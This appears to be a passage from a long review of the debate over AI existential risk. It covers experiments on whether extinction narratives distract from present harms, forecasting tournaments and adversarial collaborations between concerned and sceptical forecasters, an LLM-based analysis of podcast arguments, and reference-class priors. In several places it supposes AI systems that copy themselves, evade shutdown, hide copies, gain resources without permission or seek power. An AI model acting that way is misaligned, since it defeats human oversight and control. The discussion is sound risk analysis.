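An experiment can deal with this problem because it compares people who read about extinction with similar people who didn't. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

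One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

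The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings of AI's capability of causing them by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
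|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses that level, and it didn't appear again in the larger June experiment. Judging by its p-value, the June figure is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. In June people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

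*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true", but the study doesn't show that much. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time for new laws and a foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction research and wage theft. The experiments also tested five headlines, while critics are complaining about years of coverage and lobbying. To find out whether the warnings affected funding or legislation, researchers would have to study budgets and bills, and estimate what they would have looked like without the warnings.

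The experiments make it much less plausible that ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs when they hear about extinction. Whether the argument draws the attention of legislators and funders away from such harms is still an open question.

The philosopher Huw Price asks why we shouldn't care about both present harms and future disasters. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he criticises the editors of the journal Nature for telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. Even that risk isn't negligible, because with eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of killing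 everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and almost no present harm from AI comes close to that. Price wants people to work on both extinction risk and present harms. But Gebru and Bender could fairly reply that dividing money by expected deaths would leave very little to help a woman who can't get a flat because of an algorithm.

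### People's failings and chances to stop

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two more arguments, both of which share Gebru and Bender's emphasis on human decisions. They call one the argument from human frailty:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or poor foresight.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by guarding against those failings.
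3. People have good reasons to guard against them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

They think the last premise is the weakest, because people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every AI disaster requires a human failing. For example, several researchers who don't know each other might each do something sensible but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing. But if every accident with technology counts as human frailty, the argument no longer helps us decide what to do about AI in particular. And some failings may be impossible to correct in time. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

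Holding people responsible doesn't make the machines safe. When a dam bursts, the engineers may be to blame, but the water still drowns people. Gebru and Bender are right that companies should be held responsible for what they build, and someone who fears extinction can fully agree.

The other argument is that people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions, because a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people could intervene at each one. For the disaster to happen, people would have to build the system, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one".

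Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would come too late. Like Ord, they expect a superintelligence to get money and hide copies of itself without anyone's permission, and they add that it could hack into weapons systems. Their answer is less convincing for the slightly superhuman systems that Grace discusses, which would come first if progress is gradual.

They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. But developers would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, and then everyone would have to agree to stop. None of the leading AI companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. That is a bad sign, though companies that refuse a voluntary pause might still obey a law.

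The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the fact that people can change course doesn't tell us whether they will. The open letter was an attempt to use a checkpoint. Gebru and Bender disliked the letter, but they also deny that the race is inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Both sides therefore think people could choose differently, and they disagree mainly about which harms should make them do so.

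### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

Some of that disagreement disappears if the harms Gebru and Bender describe could lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk is that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

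The harms are more dangerous together because one can disable the remedy for another. A hospital can keep running during a power cut if it has fuel for its generator, and during a fuel shortage if it has mains power, but not if both happen in the same week. If each happens in one week out of 100, independently of the other, both happen in one week out of 10,000. If every power cut also stops fuel deliveries, both happen in one week out of 100.

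Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices are full of security holes. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments or each other. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario doesn't require a superhuman AI or one with the goal of taking over.

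An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. She gives no probability for permanent collapse, though she sees no reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. Her scenario also requires many things to go wrong, although some could probably take the place of others.

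The argument about accumulative risk can persuade people whom the short argument doesn't, because they can accept it without believing in superhuman AI, instrumental convergence or machines with goals of their own. Someone who thinks language models are Magic 8 Balls can still worry about what happens when banks and hospitals depend on them. The argument also starts with problems people already recognise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from campaign and policy groups, report that public concern rises when messages are about harms such as lost jobs.

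Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of regulators who watch different parts of society and share warnings. If she is right, money spent on reducing fraud, surveillance or insecure software also reduces existential risk, so the two camps have less reason to compete for it. But some competition would remain. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill everyone even in a healthy society, so he would have little reason to move money from alignment to fighting deepfakes. Gebru and Bender want to stop wrongful arrests whether or not those arrests would ever contribute to a collapse.

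## Where concerned and sceptical people part when their reasoning is compared

People who reject the short argument give many different reasons, and it is hard to tell from their essays which matter most to them. Two research teams have tried to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute had concerned and sceptical people argue with each other for eight weeks. Koçak and colleagues had language models compare the reasoning of podcast guests, some of whom had never spoken to each other.

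### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risk to humanity from threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with a track record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

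Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much, even though participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and an incentive to share their best arguments.

One way to choose between the groups is to see whose forecasts have been more accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall, so their records don't yet give us a reason to trust one over the other. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate over those three years, it might not be better at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

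### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little even for a smart person. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second study, run in April and May 2023, that gave people much more time.

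The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would bring their views closer. It had 11 sceptical participants, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

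The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned and sceptical participants still disagreed at the end of the debate. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers starting to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

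Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This left out a permanent loss of control that people survive in comfort, so the figures may understate what the concerned group feared.

But the definition doesn't explain much of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The sceptics thought a disaster with survivors was far more likely than extinction, but the concerned group's median was still 32 times theirs.

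One of the four explanations the researchers considered for the disagreement was that the groups hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side, and their lists for the other side mostly matched the arguments that side gave for itself. The sceptics knew that alignment is difficult, that companies have incentives to hurry, and that instrumental convergence might be a problem. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause.

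A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The concerned group argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they described the concerned case. The concerned group did include the matching sceptical argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to go extinct. In the analogy of the journey to the wedding, the groups disagreed about whether the arrival stood for survival or extinction, and perhaps only the concerned group had noticed. But the survey asked for only three arguments, so the sceptics may have known the argument about survival and thought others were better.

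These results make it harder to explain scepticism by poor information or salaries, as Bensinger and Sabien partly do. The superforecasters had spent weeks on the subject, and most of them presumably didn't work for AI companies. The failure to agree is also less surprising when compared with other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

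### What could change their minds by 2030

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case they should agree more once those years have passed. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was to happen by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

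A useful crux has to matter to a person's estimate, and its answer has to be in some doubt. Rosenberg and colleagues measure both together. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. Information theory measures her uncertainty about an event of probability *p* as

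H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The value of the question to Alice is her uncertainty now minus her average uncertainty once she knows the answer:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)].

This is about 2% of H(0.20), her total uncertainty about whether AI will destroy humanity. The crux would still have been among the better questions for the concerned group. Even when the researchers picked the best question for each individual, that question was expected to remove about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and about 10% of the median sceptic's.

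The table gives the most informative questions. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row needn't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned; sceptical) | Concerned estimate of the risk if yes; if no | Sceptical estimate of the risk if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that leading AI systems can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.1% |
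| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 18.9% | 0.2%; 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5%; 5% | 2%; 23.8% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%; 5% | 28%; 16.7% | 1%; 0.02% |
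| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%; 20% | 25%; 25% | 0.75%; 0.19% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing for the same performance after a single month's progress | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.1% | 0.3%; 0.1% |

The question about independent testers (METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or any similar group) narrowed disagreement the most. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one concerned and one sceptical person.

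In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case, the test results would mainly change the concerned person's estimate rather than bring both people towards the middle. Yael, who is concerned, puts the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, puts it at 0.2%. If testers find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly moves, so the gap widens to about 30 percentage points. If testers don't find them, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Both think the second outcome is more likely, and on average they expect the gap to shrink by about one point out of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

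A positive finding would bring the groups much closer if the gap is measured as a ratio. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the concerned estimate would be 25 times the sceptical one instead of 250 times. A tenfold rise in the estimate could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on safety, even though the gap in percentage points hardly changes.

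People who are confident must also expect the answer to any near-term question to leave their estimate of the risk roughly where it is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also think there's more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it at 1%, because that possibility alone would already bring their estimate above 0.1%.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes some sense, because if someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something. But the two groups trusted different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and if they didn't convince him now,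 he wasn't sure why he should follow them later. A crux of this kind also leaves open what would change the minds of the trusted people.

Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Even four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models, an idea Russell and LeCun had argued about at length, would have changed nothing. One participant thought a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another couldn't tell what would count as one. The idea probably mattered more to participants than this version of the question did, because the question about independent testers deals with much the same behaviour.

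A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found some of that question's criteria confusing, and thought one requirement much harder to meet than the rest for systems that run on specialised hardware. A sceptical participant had the opposite worry, that a system might meet all the criteria "but only barely".

### Agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found better evidence that the groups disagree about the longer term. Both groups nevertheless thought AI would probably match people at most mental work. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would do better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Most participants therefore accepted something close to the first line of the short argument.

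The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen. The sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

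The groups also disagreed about AI's goals. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. The groups therefore disagreed most about systems that act on their own goals, which are the subject of the second and third lines of the short argument.

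The two groups' medians were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes within the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave 30%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within that period.

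The two groups do agree here, but less than it appears from their totals. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100 and only a few per cent on the following nine centuries. The sceptics put 7.6% on the period before 2100, 12% on the century after that, and 20% on the rest. (These are medians, so they don't add up to the totals.) Spread evenly over a thousand years, the sceptics' 30% is a risk of about 0.036% a year. The concerned group's 35% before 2100 is about 0.56% a year, some 16 times as much. Someone who expects the danger mostly after 2100 can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know more about AI.

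Some sceptics were still worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies. If the second sceptic is right, governments may not need to wait for the two groups to agree before acting.

The participants were even less sure how to interpret one sign of progress, growth of more than 15% in the world economy in at least one year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither. Growth that fast would show that AI was extremely powerful, but also that people had managed to make it do useful work. It could therefore settle the disagreement about AI's economic effects without changing the one about extinction.

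Rosenberg and colleagues also think part of the gap comes from views that have little to do with AI, such as how fast the world usually changes. They studied only 22 people, chosen for their disagreement, so they can't say how common any of these reasons is among other people.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues covered far more speakers, though none of them took part in the study. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and their supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

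The models sorted the premises into five kinds: claims of fact, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. "No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely" is a claim of fact, and "AI systems will keep improving" is a forecast. Causal claims are about one thing producing or preventing another, such as LeCun's claim that personal AI assistants will block manipulation.

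On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They then looked for the root disagreements in each pair, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
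|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Forecasts are the root of a disagreement more than twice as often as their number would suggest, and facts only half as often as theirs would. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns would match. All four differences between the columns are too large to be explained by chance in which conclusions were chosen. Definitions make up the small remainder.

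One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose risk estimates are about as far apart as any. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by a bad one, and whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more.

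Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, and LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. But these conclusions don't clearly contradict each other. Most banks manage the risk of robbery quite well, though none can guarantee that it will never be robbed. To refute LeCun, Yampolskiy also needs the claim that a single failure would be fatal, so the question about second chances is probably the most important of the three.

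Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of the guests' conclusions about AI's risks and effects, not just existential risk, rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left out fewer than a tenth of their factual claims, but about a third of their causal ones. Since causal claims are the most common source of disagreement about existential risk, a short argument from either side can easily leave out the step that a listener would reject.

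Pessimistic conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. This is weak evidence against the idea that the case for worry is simpler, because the difference is tiny. If every premise were independent and 90% likely, the difference would lower the probability of the conclusion from about 56% to about 54%. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on the podcast may have felt they had to argue more fully. The count also depends on how finely a language model divides what someone said.

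The study has other limits. Fridman chose the guests, and many of them are scientists and technologists, so the results may not hold for politicians or the public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no complaint about 196 of them, but this check did not cover the harder judgement of where two speakers' reasoning diverges. Some of the labels are also debatable. The models labelled LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about past countermeasures as factual, although the two could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether AI is a similar case.

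Koçak and colleagues cite the journal version of the institute's study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), as also finding that the disagreement isn't mainly moral. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes partly from the institute's question, which asked for the probability of extinction. People who care about different things can still give the same probability, so differences in values had little chance to show up. The podcast is a better test, since guests could say whatever they liked. The method also doesn't find the same pattern on every topic. When guests argued about AI companions, forecasts caused no more than their share of the disagreement, and values seemed to cause more, although there were too few conclusions to be sure.

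### The cruxes and what would settle them

Together, the two studies suggest six questions on which concerned and sceptical people disagree. The dates come from forecasts in the institute's study, where available.

| Crux | Observation that would help to settle it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI replace people as the main force that shapes the future? | Whether people still hold that position | 2045, the concerned group's median date |
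| Will progress be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up? | A hundredfold gain in AI's efficiency within a month | 2030 |
| Will capable systems seek power that nobody meant them to have? | A developer disables an expensive system because it sought power | 2030 |
| Can developers make sure that a system's goals are the right ones? | Experts agree on a solution that should work in principle | 2030 |
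| Could AI kill everyone, including people in remote places? | Superforecasters come to expect a technology that could do it | 2030 |
| Could people recover from a serious failure? | How governments and companies respond after AI causes a deadly accident | No fixed date |

Some of these observations would be stronger evidence than others. If people are still firmly in charge in 2045, the concerned group's timetable will look wrong, but the sceptics' date of 2450 will be as uncertain as before. A sudden leap in efficiency would be strong evidence against gradual progress, but a few more years without a leap would be only weak evidence that progress is gradual.

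The crux about power-seeking requires evidence of what AI systems do as well as what they can do. The question about independent testers covers only ability, and a system that could copy itself might never try. The concerned group gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a developer would respond to power-seeking behaviour by disabling a system that had cost at least $10 million, while the sceptics gave 5%. But if it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.2%. A developer that caught and disabled such a system would also give some evidence that people can stay in control.

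If alignment were solved, the concerned group's estimate would drop to 2%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change, because they already expected people to manage. The median sceptic's estimate would be about four times as high if superforecasters came to expect the technology needed to kill everyone, but the median concerned participant already took that technology for granted. Evidence on either question could therefore change only one group's estimate.

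The disagreement over whether people could recover from AI failures is the hardest to settle. The median sceptic said that two deadly accidents caused by AI, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate to 1.3%, more than ten times their original estimate. If people responded well to such accidents, that would support LeCun's view. But if Yampolskiy is right that one failure could be final, the same long run of successful recoveries could still come before that failure.

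Much of the disagreement could remain after 2030, even though most of the dates fall by then. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the events one at a time, so nobody knows how much participants would change their estimates if several happened together. The participants were also predicting, in the spring of 2023, how they would react later. A sceptic who expected a finding by METR to raise their estimate tenfold could decide, once it was published, that the system had barely passed the test.

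## How prior beliefs and standards of evidence change the verdict

The people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could mostly state each other's best arguments, but after eight weeks of debate they disagreed almost as much as before. People can understand the same argument and still disagree because, by Bayes' rule, an argument only multiplies the odds each person already had. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 5 means that you would be five times as likely to meet an argument this good if the danger were real as if it weren't.

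### The same argument at 0.1% and at 20%

Suppose Ann and Ben hear the short argument for the first time, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 5. Ann's prior for an AI catastrophe was 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Her odds are now 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%. Ben's prior was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. His odds are now 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%.

Ann and Ben agree about how good the argument is, and neither has made a mistake. But Ann still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, while Ben now thinks it is more likely than not. The gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55. A single argument would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring Ann to even odds.

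Several independent arguments would bring Ann and Ben closer together. Four with a ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 625, which would take Ann to 38% and Ben to more than 99%. Arguments that share a doubtful premise, as many versions of the short argument do, would move Ann much less.

People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. In the institute's study, the median sceptic's estimate rose slightly, by about as much as a ratio of 1.2 would raise one person's estimate. If Ben had used that ratio instead of 5, he would have ended at 23%.

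### Choosing what to compare AI with

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, looked at where low priors come from. He was asking when AI will transform the world, not whether it will end badly, but the same reasoning applies. He thinks the reaction "that's too wild" usually means some simple way of looking at a claim makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, you might reply that there have been perhaps millions of startups and almost none became Google. She then has to explain why hers is different.

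A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is. Other startups are an obvious reference class for a startup, but it is much harder to find one for superhuman AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) collected every comparison he could find. The table gives four of them, with averages weighted by how informative he thought each estimate was.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average | Why AI may be different |
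|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a known threat, such as an asteroid, kills everyone | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | An asteroid doesn't pursue goals |
| Chance that a threatening invention causes extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | People disagree about which inventions looked threatening |
| Share of species that die out because a much cleverer one arises | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Animals didn't design human beings |
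| Share of products, such as cars and drugs, with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | Most defects harm few people |

Sceptics often compare AI risk to past predictions of doom. LeCun has likened fears of AI to old fears about coffee. Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, which suggests a prior close to zero. But if one had been right, nobody would be alive to record it, so these failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

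There are also fewer good examples than people assume. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay from spring 2026, goes through the candidates. Physicists never seriously expected the Large Hadron Collider to destroy the Earth, although frightened members of the public did. Climate scientists don't expect warming to turn Earth into Venus. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under agreed rules a year later, but they weren't worried about extinction. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons caused a comparable fear among experts, and that people worked very hard to prevent a nuclear war. Some predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. The computer failures feared in 2000 mostly didn't happen, but only after repairs that cost an estimated $300–600 billion.

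Many warnings about harms smaller than extinction were correct. *The Doomers Were Right* points out that machines did put textile workers out of work and that coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution. These examples are a fair reply to anyone who says that worriers are always wrong, but they are weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, since humanity survived both.

People who think of AI as an ordinary technology can count inventions instead. Suppose *n* threatening inventions have come and gone without killing everyone. With the starting assumption that Freitas Groff uses, which statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimated chance that the next one does so is

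0.5 / (*n* + 1).

After 10 inventions this is 4.5%, and after 100 it is 0.5%. If you instead start by treating every possible rate of extinction as equally likely, the formula is 1 / (*n* + 2), which gives 8.3% and 1%. So an estimate based on counting inventions still depends on a prior. It also depends on whether inventions like the wheel and the microwave oven count, since counting 100 inventions instead of 10 changes the answer about ninefold.

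People worried about AI often compare it to a more capable species. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander suggests that a more capable species has appeared about a dozen times in human ancestry, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and wiped out its predecessor every time. That would imply a prior of about 100%. But Freitas Groff told a reader that, as far as he could tell, modern humans may have wiped out only about one of some 18 other human species, and that a changing climate probably explains most of the other extinctions. By his count, the prior is closer to 6%. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* also questions whether cleverer species "naturally" drive others extinct.

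When a powerful society meets a weaker one, some of the weaker people usually survive, but they often lose their land and their say in what happens to it. This comparison supports a high probability of losing control and a lower one of extinction. Freitas Groff's overall figures follow the same pattern. Depending on how he combined his reference classes, the average chance of extinction from AI by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, while the average share of humanity's resources that AI would control was about 16–26%. He adds that people might still decide what AI does with those resources, so the second range isn't a probability of existential catastrophe.

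Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this kind of dispute. One person says that a hundred major inventions never wiped out humanity, the other says that a dozen successor species wiped out their predecessors, and neither can win without showing that their comparison is the better one. Someone who can't decide might give each some weight. But giving even 10% weight to a class that implies certain extinction makes your prior probability of extinction at least 10%, which can be enough to settle the dispute.

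The choice of comparison also depends on the argument itself, even though the prior is supposed to be set before considering that argument. AI looks like a new species if you expect it to pursue goals of its own, which is the second line of the short argument, and like another invention if you expect it to remain a tool. Someone who sets a high prior by thinking of gorillas, and then raises it after hearing the gorilla argument, has counted the same consideration twice.

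Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think none of these reference classes can be used to estimate the risk. An insurer's estimate of a driver's chance of an accident might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past drivers, whereas changing the reference class for AI can change the estimate by a factor of thousands. They are right that this makes any particular figure hard to defend, but the same objection applies to the reference classes that give a figure near zero.

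### Habits of mind

Bensinger attributes some of the disagreement to four attitudes that he thinks stop machine-learning researchers from acting on a risk that many of them accept. They make predictions that sound moderate when they should be making careful decisions. They wait for an alarm that everyone will recognise, although any real sign of danger will be open to dispute. They expect future AI to be more of the same, so they are reassured that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was harmless, even though future systems may have little in common with it. And they think about extinction abstractly, as when people who would be horrified to hear that one child had cancer calmly discuss the death of every child.

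This plausibly explains some people's inaction, but it assumes that the risk is serious. One reader objected that many researchers doubt that abstract arguments can tell anyone much about the future, so they aren't mishandling a danger they believe in. A probability these researchers give when asked may not express a settled belief. In the reader's view, Bensinger would do better to offer them evidence from real systems than to tell them to be braver.

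Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes the same division in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. They worry about systems with the wrong objectives because of cases like Facebook's recommendation software. People who take the Philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems they can imagine. They worry about the same problem because of thought experiments like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

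The two approaches lead to different research. An engineer considers a self-driving car's failure in unfamiliar conditions an important problem in its own right. A philosopher may expect more data to fix it, and worry instead about tasks for which people can't supply the right answers even in principle. Steinhardt says that people firmly committed to one approach tend to regard the other's work as confused or irrelevant.

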